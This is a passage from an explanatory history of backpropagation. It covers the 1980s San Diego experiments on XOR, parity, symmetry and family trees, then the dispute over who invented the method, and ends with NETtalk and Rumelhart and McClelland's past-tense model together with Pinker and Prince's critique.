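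The solution was roughly a mirror image of the hand-made network in the same report. The hidden unit had a bias of 2.2 and a weight of −6.4 from each input, so it came on only when both inputs were off. The output unit was on by default, with a bias of 6.3, a weight of −4.2 from each input and a weight of −9.4 from the hidden unit. The hidden unit turned it off when both inputs were off, and the two inputs together turned it off when both were on. The printed weights give outputs of about 0.10 and 0.11 in the two cases that should be 0, and 0.88 in the two that should be 1, close to the practical targets of 0.1 and 0.9.

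Yves Chauvin, a student in the San Diego laboratory, varied the number of hidden units. With two hidden units and no direct connections, the network needed an average of about 245 presentations to learn XOR, compared with about 120 with 32 hidden units. He also varied the step size in a network with eight hidden units. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.75 cut the average from about 450 presentations to 68, but learning became unstable above 0.75.

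XOR is the two-input case of Minsky and Papert's parity task, which is difficult because changing any single input changes the answer. The group tried parity problems with two to eight inputs. A network with four hidden units solved the four-input problem after 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns.

The hidden units in that network had learned to count the inputs that were off. One came on if at least one input was off, another if at least two were off, and so on. Their weights to the output alternated between positive and negative, so each additional active unit reversed the answer. The researchers had not thought of this solution before they saw it. It is consistent with Minsky and Papert's theorem that parity requires a detector covering every point, because each hidden unit received every input. The new result was that the network learned these detectors without anyone designing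 them.

### The encoder, symmetry and a pair of letters

Rumelhart and colleagues also tried the encoder task from the Boltzmann machine paper. Their network had eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, and had to turn on the output that matched the single active input. The trained network gave some hidden units an intermediate value of 0.5. For example, it represented the first input as (0.5, 0, 0) and the second as (0, 1, 0). A Boltzmann machine could not do this because its units are always either on or off.

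In a harder version, four input patterns had to pass through a single hidden unit. After 5,226 presentations, the unit took a different activation level for each pattern, roughly 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and the layers above it turned these levels back into four separate answers.

In the symmetry task, the network had to say whether a row of six on/off inputs was the same read from either end. One input tells nothing about symmetry by itself, so adding up evidence from separate inputs cannot work. The network described in *Nature* had two hidden units and solved the task after 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible rows. The weights from the six inputs to one hidden unit were

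14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

and the other hidden unit had almost the same weights with the signs reversed. Inputs in mirror positions have opposite weights, so in a symmetrical row they cancel and each hidden unit receives zero. Both hidden units have a negative bias and stay off, and a positive bias then turns the output unit on.

The sizes of the weights on each half of the row are in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible patterns on one half gives a different sum, and only its mirror image on the other half can cancel it exactly. If the row is not symmetrical, there is a remainder. A positive remainder turns on one hidden unit, a negative remainder turns on the other, and either unit turns the output off. Rumelhart and colleagues had not expected two hidden units to be enough.

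They also trained a network to tell a T from a C, each made of five squares, in any position and in four orientations. They built some knowledge into the network by connecting each hidden unit only to a three-by-three patch of the input grid and requiring all the hidden units to have the same weights, so whatever the network learned in one place applied everywhere. In one run the common weights were +2 at the centre of the patch and −1 around it. The tip of a T's stem has only one neighbouring square in its patch, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. Every square of a C has at least two, which gives 0 or less. The network learned the task in 5,000 to 10,000 presentations of the eight shapes.

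These experiments showed that gradient descent could find useful hidden units for several quite different tasks. In most of them, though, the network had seen every possible case during training, so the results give little evidence of whether it would be right about a new case. Rumelhart and colleagues admitted that on small problems the network sometimes got new cases wrong.

### Learning about two families

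The main test of new cases in the *Nature* letter used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and 12 people each. Each fact had the form person, relationship, person, as in "Colin has aunt Jennifer". The two trees gave 104 facts across 12 relationships, such as father and niece, if all the correct answers to one question count as a single fact, as with Colin's two aunts, Jennifer and Margaret.

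The input layer had one unit for each of 24 people and 12 relationships. The 24 person units fed six hidden units, and the 12 relationship units fed another six. These 12 hidden units fed a central layer of 12, which fed a layer of six, which fed 24 output units, one for each person. For the question "Who are Colin's aunts?", the input units for Colin and "aunt" were on, and the correct response was to turn on the output units for Margaret and Jennifer.

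This arrangement deliberately gave the network no information about which people were similar. The inputs for Colin and his sister were no more alike than those for Colin and an Italian grandmother. To treat similar people similarly, the network had to learn the similarities from the facts. The researchers trained it on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 sweeps. They also shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change, so that weights that were not useful decayed towards zero and the rest were easier to interpret.

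Three of the six hidden units for people had clear meanings. One mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another represented a person's generation, with an intermediate value for the middle generation, and a third represented the person's branch of the family. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so an English person and the corresponding Italian had very similar patterns. This distributed representation let the network apply what it learned about one family to the other.

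Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, explained how these features could produce an answer. If the first person belongs to the oldest generation and the relationship is "husband", the answer must also belong to that generation. If the first person is Italian, so is the answer. He called such steps micro-inferences. Each one narrows the choice and applies to many facts. None of the six units for people represented sex, which surprised him at first. This was probably because every relationship in the list already determines the sex of the answer. One of the hidden units for relationships did encode it.

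The network described in *Nature* correctly completed all four facts left out of training. It could not have done this by memorizing which people went together, because the correct answer in each test had never appeared with that first person during training. Guessing at random among the 24 people would almost never give four correct answers.

Four tests are still very few, since a network that got new facts right only three times in four would get all four right nearly a third of the time. Hinton's conference paper reports two runs from different starting weights, and in one of them the network missed one of the four. He counted an answer as correct if the right output units were above 0.5 and all the others were below it, a less strict standard than the one for the training facts.

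Later evidence was less favourable. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, wrote that the 1986 network typically made one or two errors with four facts left out, and had trouble when more were missing. They were presenting a new method that made no errors with 12 left out, so they had some reason to stress the weakness of the old one, but one of them had built it. (They counted 112 facts, because eight of the questions have two correct answers.)

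The experiment is stronger evidence about what the hidden units represent than about how reliably the network generalises. The weights clearly encode generation, nationality and family branch, although nobody had supplied these categories. Hinton later treated this small network as a forerunner of language models.

A test with sequences gave a similar result. Rumelhart and colleagues used a recurrent network, in which units can feed back to themselves and to one another. To train it, they treated each moment in time as a separate layer and required every layer to have the same weights. The network received two letters and had to produce four digits. The first letter determined the first two digits, and the second letter the last two. After 260 sweeps through 20 of the 25 sequences, the network completed four of the remaining five correctly. With different starting weights, it completed all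 five correctly.

A network can also learn the wrong regularities. Plaut and Hinton found this when they trained one to distinguish two kinds of artificial sound pattern hidden in noise. With a fixed set of 1,000 examples, the network learned to use accidental features of the noise and did badly on new examples. When they trained it on 250,000 examples, each with fresh noise, it was right 97.8 per cent of the time.

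### Local minima

The best-known objection to gradient descent was that it might stop at a local minimum, and the 1985 report describes two tasks where this happened. In hundreds of runs on XOR, the network failed twice, both times with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output. It gave the right answer in two of the four cases and 0.5 in the other two. More training only made the weights larger. A step size of 0.5 or more, instead of 0.25, let the network escape the minimum.

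Binary addition was worse. The task was to add two numbers from 0 to 3, and the smallest adequate network had two hidden units, one for each carry. Only one of these units could send its output to the other, so the lower carry had to be in that unit. But the network learned the lowest digit of the sum first, before the need to pass on a carry affected which unit it used, and about half the time it used the wrong one. It then got every sum right except 3 + 3, for which it answered 4. With one extra hidden unit, it always learned the task.

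Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that poor local minima are rare. In *Nature* they wrote that they had encountered them only in networks with just enough connections for the task. They reasoned that each additional connection adds a dimension to the space of possible weights, and that the extra dimensions may provide paths around barriers that would trap the network in a lower-dimensional space. The failures on XOR and addition fit this explanation, as does the success of the extra hidden unit.

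The textbook chapter gives a small example of a local minimum. It uses the three-unit network from the update above, again without biases, but the output must now copy an input of either 0 or 1. In the best solution, both weights are large and negative, and the summed squared error is 0.25. At the local minimum, both weights are positive and the error is about 0.45. Gradient descent from the earlier starting weights, 0.5 and 1.0, leads to this local minimum. If the biases can also change, the network has two perfect solutions, one with positive weights and one with negative weights, and gradient descent can go toward either.

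In their 1985 report, the San Diego researchers claimed to have "answered Minsky and Papert's challenge". That was fair in practice, since multilayer machines had plainly proved fruitful. But the researchers had no convergence theorem for these machines. Their evidence came from experience with small tasks, and they said they did not know how often local minima occurred.

Later theory has mostly supported the claim for large networks. A point with no slope is a local minimum only if the error surface curves upwards from it in every direction. If the surface curves downwards in even one direction, the point is a saddle and gradient descent can move on. With millions of weights, a flat point with a high error is much more likely to be a saddle than a local minimum. Theorists have also proved that in some extremely wide networks, gradient descent from random weights brings the training error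 close to zero. The proofs rely on assumptions that real networks only partly meet, and they do not show that the network will be right about new cases. In practice, large networks trained from different random weights usually reach similar errors, though small networks can still get stuck.

Speed was the more pressing problem in the 1980s. Plaut and Hinton thought the method's main drawback was that learning time grew with the size of the network and the task. When they increased the number of hidden units from 10 to 100 on the task with 20 pairs of patterns, the average learning time rose from 212 sweeps to 531, the opposite of what Chauvin had found with XOR. This happened because each output unit now had ten times as many incoming weights, and when they all changed together, its total input moved too far. Making the step size smaller for units with more inputs cut the time to 121 sweeps.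 Adding hidden layers also slowed learning. On a similar task with 10 pairs, a network with one hidden layer needed 100 sweeps on average, and one with four needed 373.

### The brain

The PDP group wanted to explain how people think, but Rumelhart and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that the procedure in its current form was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". Hinton gave the reasons in his conference paper. The error signals travel backwards along the same connections that carry the outputs forwards, and on the way back the units multiply them by a slope instead of applying the logistic function. He knew of nothing in the brain that worked like this. The method also needs someone to supply the desired output, although he thought there might be a way around that. In recurrent networks, each unit has to store all its past outputs until the backward pass is over.

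The researchers still thought the results mattered for the study of the brain. Gradient descent had produced useful internal representations, so it was worth looking for a way real neurons might carry it out. Much later, Hinton came to think that backpropagation might be a better way to learn than whatever the brain uses.

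## Who invented backpropagation

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularized backpropagation but were not the first to discover it. Arguments about who was first are confusing because people use "invented" for at least four different achievements.

| Achievement | People and dates |
|---|---|
| Working out slopes backwards through a chain of stages | Henry Kelley 1960, Arthur Bryson 1961, Stuart Dreyfus 1962 |
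| Turning this into an efficient computer method for any network of calculations | Seppo Linnainmaa 1970 |
| Using it to train neural networks | Paul Werbos 1974 (discussion) and 1982, David Rumelhart 1982 (published 1985), David Parker 1985, Yann LeCun 1985 |
| Showing that it gives hidden units useful internal representations | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams 1985–86 |

Frank Rosenblatt in 1962 and Shun'ichi Amari in 1967 also set out to train hidden units, but without the efficient backward calculation.

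Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) gives the fullest dated list of precursors. Schmidhuber, who directs a Swiss AI laboratory, is a party to the dispute because he thinks the field has neglected his own group's work too. In a shorter post, *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014), he says he looked at the original papers and talked to some of the pioneers.

### Control theory around 1960

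Control engineers needed the backward calculation to plan the path of a rocket or a vehicle. Suppose a car starts at rest and loses a tenth of its speed every second. The driver can add speed at the end of each second and wants the speed after three seconds to be 1. The error is half the squared difference between the final speed and 1.

If the driver does nothing, the final speed is 0. From that baseline, a little speed added at the end of the third second lowers the error at a rate of 1. Speed added a second earlier shrinks by a tenth before the end, so it lowers the error at a rate of 0.9, and speed added at the end of the first second lowers it at a rate of 0.81. Each rate is 0.9 times the one after it, so an engineer can calculate the last rate first and work backward. In a neural network, the layers correspond to the seconds and the weights to the driver's choices.

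Kelley and Bryson derived such methods using the calculus of variations, and in 1962 Dreyfus simplified the derivation so that it needed only the chain rule. Gottfried Leibniz had written down the chain rule in 1676, with a sign error. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, argues that this does not make backpropagation Leibniz's invention, because there are many inefficient ways to apply the chain rule to a large network.

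The methods of the early 1960s were already fairly efficient. They passed slopes from one stage back to the previous one using a table of how every number at one stage affects every number at the next. They had no special way to handle connections that skip a stage, or tables that were mostly zeros. If each of 100 numbers depends on only 10 of the 100 before it, 9,000 of the table's 10,000 entries are zero, and a better method would ignore them. Schmidhuber allows that such improvements may have seemed obvious to the control engineers. Liu goes further and thinks control theory leads almost inevitably to backpropagation.

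### Linnainmaa's thesis

As a master's student at the University of Helsinki, Linnainmaa studied how rounding errors build up. A computer rounds most of the numbers it calculates, and each small error affects the later steps. If a program adds two numbers and multiplies the sum by 100, an error of 0.001 in the sum becomes an error of 0.1 in the answer. To estimate the total error, one needs the slope of the answer with respect to every intermediate result. Linnainmaa showed how to get all these slopes in a single backward pass.

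Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis, written in Finnish, expresses the total rounding error of a calculation as a series in the small errors made at each step. In *2011*, an essay about an image-recognition network, Schmidhuber (2021) refers readers to chapters 6 and 7 of the thesis and to the FORTRAN program on pages 58 to 60. Liu found two algorithms in Linnainmaa's 1976 English-language paper, one for first derivatives and one for first and second derivatives together.

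The method works for any calculation made up of differentiable steps, however they are connected. Specialists call it the reverse mode of automatic differentiation. The survey *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) describes backpropagation as essentially this method applied to a neural network and its error measure. Widely used neural-network software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow relies on it.

Schmidhuber has good grounds for calling Linnainmaa's thesis the first publication of the modern algorithm. But the thesis does not discuss neural networks, and Linnainmaa did not use the slopes he calculated to improve anything. Liu says that hardly anyone cited it before the 2010s.

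### Rosenblatt, Amari and Werbos

The name comes from Rosenblatt's 1962 book, which described a "back-propagating error-correction procedure" for a perceptron with two trainable layers. The procedure used rules of thumb to assign errors to the hidden units based on the errors at the output units. Rosenblatt found that the system became unstable unless the first layer changed much more slowly than the second. His threshold units had no usable slopes, so the procedure was not backpropagation in the later sense.

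Amari came closer to backpropagation in 1967, when he proposed training all the layers of a network together by gradient descent, with a small change to the weights after each example. According to Schmidhuber, Amari and his student Saito tried this on a five-layer network with two trainable layers, and the network learned to separate patterns that no single layer could. Schmidhuber adds that backpropagation is generally more efficient than Amari's method.

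Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, arrived at the idea of backpropagation around 1971 through the work of Sigmund Freud. He read Freud as saying that if A causes B and B carries an emotional charge, some of the charge flows back to A in proportion to the strength of the association. If the charge is an error signal and the association is a weight, this is close to the rule for a hidden unit's error signal. Werbos offered his professors a paper on training multilayer perceptrons. In a 1993 interview quoted by Liu, he recalled that they first doubted the method would work and later said it was too simple for a Harvard doctorate.

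The political scientist Karl Deutsch then gave Werbos an acceptable application. Deutsch had a theory of nationalism and political assimilation that his students could not fit to data. The standard statistical method was too slow, so Werbos programmed his backward method to do the fitting, and it worked. His 1974 dissertation, *Beyond Regression*, contains a general chain rule for what he called ordered derivatives, which include all the later effects of a change, and applies the method to forecasting.

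The main worked example in Werbos's dissertation was a forecasting model, and accounts differ on how much the dissertation has to do with neural networks. Liu treats it as the original reference for neural-network backpropagation and thinks Werbos most deserves to be called the originator. Schmidhuber finds only some preliminary discussion of neural networks in it. He dates the first use of the efficient method for neural networks to a paper Werbos gave in 1981 and published in 1982. He calls that paper the first "application" in one place and writes in another that Werbos "proposed" to train networks this way. If Werbos's recollection is right, he had the method and intended to use it on neural networks by the early 1970s. He had published the proposal by 1982.

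### Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun

Rumelhart became interested in neural networks at a conference in June 1979 and decided to spend five years on them. He had read *Perceptrons* and knew about Rosenblatt's attempt to send errors backwards, which he thought lacked a principle. He also knew the delta rule for a single layer of linear units. In a 1995 interview, he recalled deciding to pretend that a network with several layers was linear, work out the slopes on that basis, and then put in the smooth nonlinear units. Liu dates this to 1982.

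Parker and LeCun independently found similar methods. Parker published his in a 1985 technical report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. LeCun, then a doctoral student in Paris, published his in French the same year. LeCun's procedure passed desired values rather than slopes back to the hidden units, so it was closely related to backpropagation but not quite the same.

The San Diego researchers acknowledged both in their 1985 report and in the *Nature* letter, but did not cite Werbos or Linnainmaa in either. Rumelhart later said that he had not known about Werbos and that "maybe we should have done better scholarship". He counted "at least three and maybe more" independent discoveries. He accepted that Amari's might be one, but said Amari "didn't do anything with it". That claim is hard to reconcile with the experiment Schmidhuber describes.

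### Schmidhuber's complaint and Hinton's reply

In 2019 Hinton won the Honda Prize, an international award from a foundation linked to the car maker. Honda's announcement listed the backpropagation algorithm among the technologies he "has created". The University of Toronto was more careful, writing in *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton, pioneer in deep learning* that he and his collaborators had developed an approach in 1986 "based on the backpropagation algorithm".

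Schmidhuber published a 6,300-word critique in April 2020. As Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* reported, he listed six false or misleading attributions in Honda's announcement and argued that Hinton had helped to cause them by leaving earlier work out of his best-known publications. Hinton answered on the website Reddit:

"I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation."

Hinton wrote that Rumelhart had invented backpropagation independently, long after people in other fields had, and that the San Diego authors had failed to cite earlier inventors because they did not know the history. He claimed to have clearly demonstrated that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, and said that this had made it popular. He called press reports that he was the inventor "completely wrong".

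Schmidhuber was right on the point about Honda, and Hinton agreed with him. Hinton's claim about the demonstration also has good support. The family-tree experiment showed what the hidden units had learned more clearly than any earlier result in this history, and Hinton alone wrote the conference paper that analysed it. But Rumelhart and Williams co-wrote the report and the *Nature* letter with him, so "I was the person" gives them too little credit. Schmidhuber accepts that the 1985 experiments showed useful internal representations. He says Amari's network had learned some nearly two decades earlier, though by a different method and on a single small task.

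Ignorance can excuse the omissions of 1986 but not later ones. Schmidhuber's rule is that people who reinvent something and find out afterwards must say so. In 2015 LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton published a review of deep learning in *Nature*, and Schmidhuber complained in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that they cited their own papers on backpropagation and a few others but not the method's inventors. His complaint is only partly fair. The review attributed the discovery to several groups in the 1970s and 1980s and cited Werbos's dissertation and Parker's report, but it left out Linnainmaa and the control engineers.

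Schmidhuber also disputes the usual account of the 1960s, in which nobody could train a network with hidden layers. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, published a method in 1965 that added layers one at a time, fitted each by regression, and used separate data to remove units that did not help. By 1971 one of their networks had eight layers. The method was not backpropagation, because the layers did not learn together from the final error. Its existence means that the American groups were describing the limits of the methods they knew, and that Minsky and Papert overlooked a working alternative.

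### Complaints about the Nobel Prize

The argument started again when Hopfield and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Stephen Grossberg, in *The Nobel Prizes in Physics to Hopfield and Hinton*, wrote to fellow neuroscientists that both men had won for models they did not discover. Against Hinton he listed Amari in 1967, Werbos in 1974 and Parker in 1982 as earlier developers of backpropagation. (Parker had filed an invention report at Stanford in 1982, which probably explains why others date his work to 1985.)

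Those precedents are real, but they have little bearing on Hinton's Nobel Prize. The committee based its case for him mainly on the Boltzmann machine, and its background document described the 1986 work by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams as a reinvention of backpropagation.

Grossberg's claim about Hopfield is more relevant. He says that between 1967 and 1972 he published the equations behind Hopfield's 1984 network, which used continuous values. In 1983, he and Michael Cohen also published a function that acts as an energy for a wider class of networks. These dates precede Hopfield's 1984 paper but are less of a problem for his 1982 paper, which already had an energy function for two-valued units. Amari's work is a stronger precedent for the 1982 network. Schmidhuber points out that in 1972 Amari published a version of the Ising model that could learn to associate patterns.

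Grossberg was also defending a rival to backpropagation, his own adaptive resonance theory, a model of how brains learn. He contrasted the two and called backpropagation untrustworthy and unreliable. He had come across Werbos's version in the early 1970s, when Werbos was looking for a sponsor. According to Werbos, Grossberg told him that the work had either already been done or was wrong, but that he wasn't sure which.

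*Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, included a defence of Werbos that compared the popularisers of backpropagation to Voltaire, who made Newton's discoveries known on the Continent but did not make them himself. Marcus also quoted Steve Hanson, whom he called a long-time defender of Hinton, as agreeing that the Nobel committee did not know the history of neural networks very well.

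### Why earlier versions went unnoticed

Some of the early work was hard to find. Few people interested in neural networks would have read a Finnish thesis on rounding errors. Werbos first published his method as a command in the manual for a statistics program at MIT. In 1975 he lent his dissertation to Laveen Kanal, an expert on pattern recognition, who lost track of it under other papers and later wondered whether a title that mentioned neural networks would have made a difference. When Werbos wrote about the method in a journal in 1978, the appendix explaining it was cut to meet the page limit.

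Even specialists in optimisation often did not know that slopes could be found with so little computation. In *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, Griewank (2012) quotes a 1982 article by Philip Wolfe, who called it a common misconception that finding all the slopes of a function of n variables takes about n + 1 times as much computation as calculating the function. Wolfe wrote that, with care, the ratio is usually about 1.5.

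The prevailing model of the neuron was another obstacle. Since 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as logical switches, most researchers had thought of a neuron as either firing or not firing. Werbos recalled showing Minsky recordings in which neurons fired in volleys of varying strength, which would justify using a unit with a smooth output. By his account, Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron produced ones and zeros, and that no one would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. Widrow told an interviewer that his group would have given their "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation, but their units had sharp thresholds and nobody was thinking of smooth ones.

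Many researchers also distrusted gradient descent. Minsky had built a learning machine that estimated one slope at a time by changing a single variable and observing the result. It worked so badly that he lost interest in the approach. In a later interview, he said he had known of Werbos's idea but thought it took too many repetitions, typically 100,000, and would get stuck at a local minimum. He also said the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow for it.

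The cost of computing explains part of the delay. Schmidhuber estimates that computing was about 1,000 times cheaper in 1985 than in 1970. But the small demonstrations did not need 1985 machines. The XOR run of 558 sweeps took well under a million arithmetic operations, which a large computer of 1970 could have done in seconds.

The events of 1982 to 1985 are the best evidence that scepticism mattered, because Hinton had heard about the method directly from Rumelhart and had computers to test it on. He first told Rumelhart that it could not work, because identical hidden units would stay identical, a problem that random starting weights solve. He then objected that it would get stuck in local minima. When he tried it, he was looking for an obscure effect, unusually fast relearning of something the network had partly forgotten. He did not find it and lost interest. Rumelhart had doubts too.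 At a 1983 meeting in Pittsburgh, he had slides on backpropagation ready but decided at the last minute to talk about another method.

Hinton returned to backpropagation after more than a year of trying to improve Boltzmann machines, which performed worse if he trained them for too long. He asked his students to program backpropagation, but they all refused, arguing, much as Minsky had, that real neurons could not send each other real numbers. So he wrote the program himself over a weekend. On the encoder task, the hidden units did not have the on/off codes he expected, and he was about to conclude that the method had failed when he noticed that the error was zero.

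Sejnowski tried backpropagation soon after Rumelhart showed it to him in 1983 and found it about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine. The group added the chapter on backpropagation to *Parallel Distributed Processing* when the other chapters were nearly finished.

### Would someone else have found it?

Linnainmaa, Werbos, Rumelhart and Parker found the method independently, and LeCun found something close to it. Kelley, Bryson and Amari had worked out much of it earlier. With so many people reaching it separately, its discovery probably did not depend on any one of them. If Rumelhart had never taken up neural networks, Werbos's paper would still have appeared in 1982 and Parker's and LeCun's in 1985.

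The discoveries of the 1980s were not entirely independent, since the researchers had read some of the same books and were working on the same well-known problem. By then the problem was clear, the calculus was centuries old, and computers were cheap enough for experiments, so arguably anyone who approached it with smooth units had a good chance of finding the answer.

Several people discovered backpropagation independently, which is strong evidence that the algorithm did not depend on Hinton. He later made a similar point about AI research as a whole when interviewers asked about his responsibility for it. Multiple discovery is weaker evidence that his work made no difference to when people started using the algorithm. The method existed for about fifteen years with almost no effect on neural-network research, and even Hinton set it aside for a time after a colleague explained it to him.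 A set of experiments with results that people could inspect changed their minds. Sejnowski's quick success and LeCun's continuing work suggest that convincing demonstrations would have come from somewhere else within a few years, though that is a guess.

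## NETtalk, the past-tense model and the dispute over language

After his first success with backpropagation, Sejnowski worked with Charles Rosenberg of Princeton to train a network that turned written English into speech sounds, so people could hear the results. At about the same time, Rumelhart and McClelland built a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. English spelling and English verbs both follow patterns with many exceptions, and most linguists thought that people handled the patterns by applying rules. Nobody had written such rules into either network, and whether the networks had made rules unnecessary became one of the main arguments about connectionism.

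### Reading English aloud

English spelling is only a partial guide to pronunciation. The "a" is long in "gave" and "brave" but not in "have". DECtalk, a commercial speech system of the time, stored the pronunciations of common and irregular words in a table and applied rules to the rest. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) replaced both the table and the rules with a single network called NETtalk.

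The text moves through a window seven characters wide, and at each step the network has to give the sound of the middle character. When the window contains "a cat" with a space on either side, the middle character is "c" and the correct sound is /k/. The other six characters help determine the sound, since "c" is hard in "cat" but soft in "cent".

Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, for the letters, punctuation and word boundaries, and only one is on at a time. These 203 inputs feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Most of the outputs stand for features of speech, such as where in the mouth a sound is made and whether the vocal cords vibrate. Five represent stress and syllable boundaries. The program picks the sound whose features best match the output. The network has 309 units and 18,320 connections. Counting one threshold per unit, it has 18,629 adjustable weights.

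The first training text was a 1,024-word transcript of a first-grade child's informal speech. Backpropagation adjusted the weights after each word. After 50 passes through the text, the network gave the right sound 95 per cent of the time. On the next 439 words from the same child, which were not used in training, it was right 78 per cent of the time.

These figures count individual sounds, not whole words. If the errors fell at random, a word with five sounds would be entirely correct about 77 per cent of the time in the training text and 29 per cent in the new text. But many of the errors were near misses, such as the "th" of "thesis" in place of the "th" of "these", so listeners could still follow the speech.

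On the 1,000 most common English words, the network got 82 per cent of the sounds right without hidden units and 98 per cent with 120 of them. Sejnowski and Rosenberg then tested the larger network on a dictionary of 20,012 words, most of them new to it, and it got 77 per cent right. Five passes of training on the whole dictionary raised this to 90 per cent.

### Damage and babbling

Sejnowski and Rosenberg also damaged a trained network by adding a random amount to every weight. Changes of up to 0.5 in either direction had little effect, although the average weight was only 0.8 in size. Performance declined gradually with larger changes, and no single unit or connection was essential. The damaged network relearned much faster than it had learned the first time.

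This tolerance means that each weight needs only about 4 bits of precision, or 16 possible values. The whole network therefore holds about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary and its pronunciations take up nearly 2 million. NETtalk could not have stored the dictionary as a list, so it must have used regularities in the spelling. When the researchers trained three networks from different random starting weights, the final weights were completely different, but the hidden units grouped letters and sounds in much the same way. All three separated vowels from consonants first.

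The sound of the network learning impressed audiences most. Sejnowski and Rosenberg sent its output to DECtalk's speech synthesiser, bypassing DECtalk's own pronunciation rules. Early in training, the network distinguished vowels from consonants but used one sound for all vowels and another for all consonants, so it seemed to babble. It then learned the boundaries between words and produced what sounded like made-up words. After ten passes through the training data, the speech was understandable. People who knew no calculus could hear the network improve with practice, and it sounded like a child learning to talk. Sejnowski played recordings of these stages in his talks, and the American television programme *Today* featured the network.

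NETtalk's resemblance to a child was partly misleading, because children babble years before they can read, and NETtalk was learning to read aloud. It also started with a list of speech features that Sejnowski and Rosenberg had chosen, and its voice came from DECtalk. They called the network too simple to be a good model of how people learn to read. But they had shown that one small network could learn most of the regularities of English spelling together with many of the exceptions.

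### Past tenses without a rule

Rumelhart and McClelland made a stronger claim about people. They chose the past tense because linguists often cited it as evidence that children learn rules. At first, children use a few past tenses correctly, most of them irregular, such as "came" and "went". Later they say "comed" and "goed", and sometimes "camed" and "wented". They also add "-ed" to verbs an experimenter has invented. Eventually they use the irregular forms correctly again. Adults do not say "goed", so children cannot be copying it, and the usual explanation was that they had learned a rule.

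In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, Rumelhart and McClelland offered another explanation. They compared language to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls of wax pressing against one another. A rule can describe the shape, but the wax contains no statement of it. They wanted to show that a network could make the same errors as children, and in the same way.

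Rumelhart and McClelland had first issued this work in October 1985, a month after the San Diego report on backpropagation, but the model did not use backpropagation and had no hidden units. It had 460 input units for the verb and 460 output units for its past tense, with a weight between each input and each output. They trained these 211,600 weights with Rosenblatt's perceptron rule. The output units turned on probabilistically, as in a Boltzmann machine.

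The hardest part of the design was representing words of different lengths with a fixed set of units. Rumelhart and McClelland broke each word into overlapping triples of sounds, called Wickelphones after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren. "Cat" becomes start-k-a, k-a-t and a-t-end. Because each triple contains a sound and its neighbours, the triples usually fit together in only one way, so the network does not need to store their order.

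With 35 sounds there are more than 42,000 possible triples, and a network with a unit for each would need about two billion connections. The researchers therefore replaced the sounds with broader features. One unit, for example, came on for any word with a vowel between two consonants that block the air in the mouth, as in "came" or "pat". They also turned on many units for similar triples, so that what the network learned about one verb would carry over to similar-sounding verbs. A fixed procedure encoded the words this way, and another turned the output back into sounds.

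### Where "goed" comes from

A toy network in the same chapter, with eight input and eight output units, shows why the errors appear. Every input pattern contains one unit from 1–3, one from 4–6, and either 7 or 8. In regular cases, the output keeps the first two units and swaps 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The one exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the toy network on these two examples, and it learned both fairly well. They then trained it on all 18 possible patterns. Nine of them contain unit 7. In eight of those, the network should replace unit 7 with unit 8, and the ninth is the exception. The network quickly learned the swap and began to get the exception wrong. The perceptron rule changes weights only after an error, so once the network got the regular patterns right nearly every time, most of the remaining changes came from the exception.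 After 500 passes, the network got the exception right as well.

Training on real verbs followed the same plan. The model first went through ten very common verbs ten times. Eight were irregular, including "come", "go" and "take". The researchers then added 410 less common verbs, of which 334 were regular, and ran the model through all 420 another 190 times. Performance on the common irregular verbs fell as soon as the new verbs were added. For about 20 passes, the model's output matched regularised forms of these verbs better than the correct ones. Performance then slowly recovered.

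During this training, the researchers gave the model a few candidate words, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved", and measured how well each matched its output. Letting the model generate words freely throughout would have taken more than three years of computer time, so they did this only at the end, with 86 new verbs. The model correctly produced "wept" and "clung", but also produced "catched" and "digged".

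The model also matched some finer details of children's speech. Preschool children tend to leave verbs that already end in "t" or "d" unchanged, and so did the model. During training, forms like "wented" became more common relative to forms like "goed", as they do when children get older. Rumelhart and McClelland had not designed the model to produce these effects, so the effects are better evidence for the model than the fall and recovery, which depended on the training schedule.

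### Pinker and Prince on the verb model

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Alan Prince, a linguist at Brandeis University, replied in 1988 with *On Language and Connectionism*. They praised the model as a "tour de force" for its precise predictions, then examined it piece by piece. They accepted that networks might carry out rules, as circuits carry out a computer program, but disputed the claim that networks could make rules unnecessary.

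They first objected that the encoding could not distinguish all words, because some break down into exactly the same triples. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal", meaning "straight", and "albalbal", meaning "ramrod straight". Both contain only the triples start-a-l, a-l-b, l-b-a, b-a-l and a-l-end, so the model could not tell them apart. Rumelhart and McClelland had found no such clash among their English verbs.

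A code should also represent similar-sounding words in similar ways. "Slit" and "silt" share no triples, although people easily confuse such sequences and English has swapped sounds this way before, as when "brid" became "bird". The broader features only partly solved this problem. The code also did not rule out patterns that no language uses. For example, the model could learn to reverse every word as easily as to copy it.

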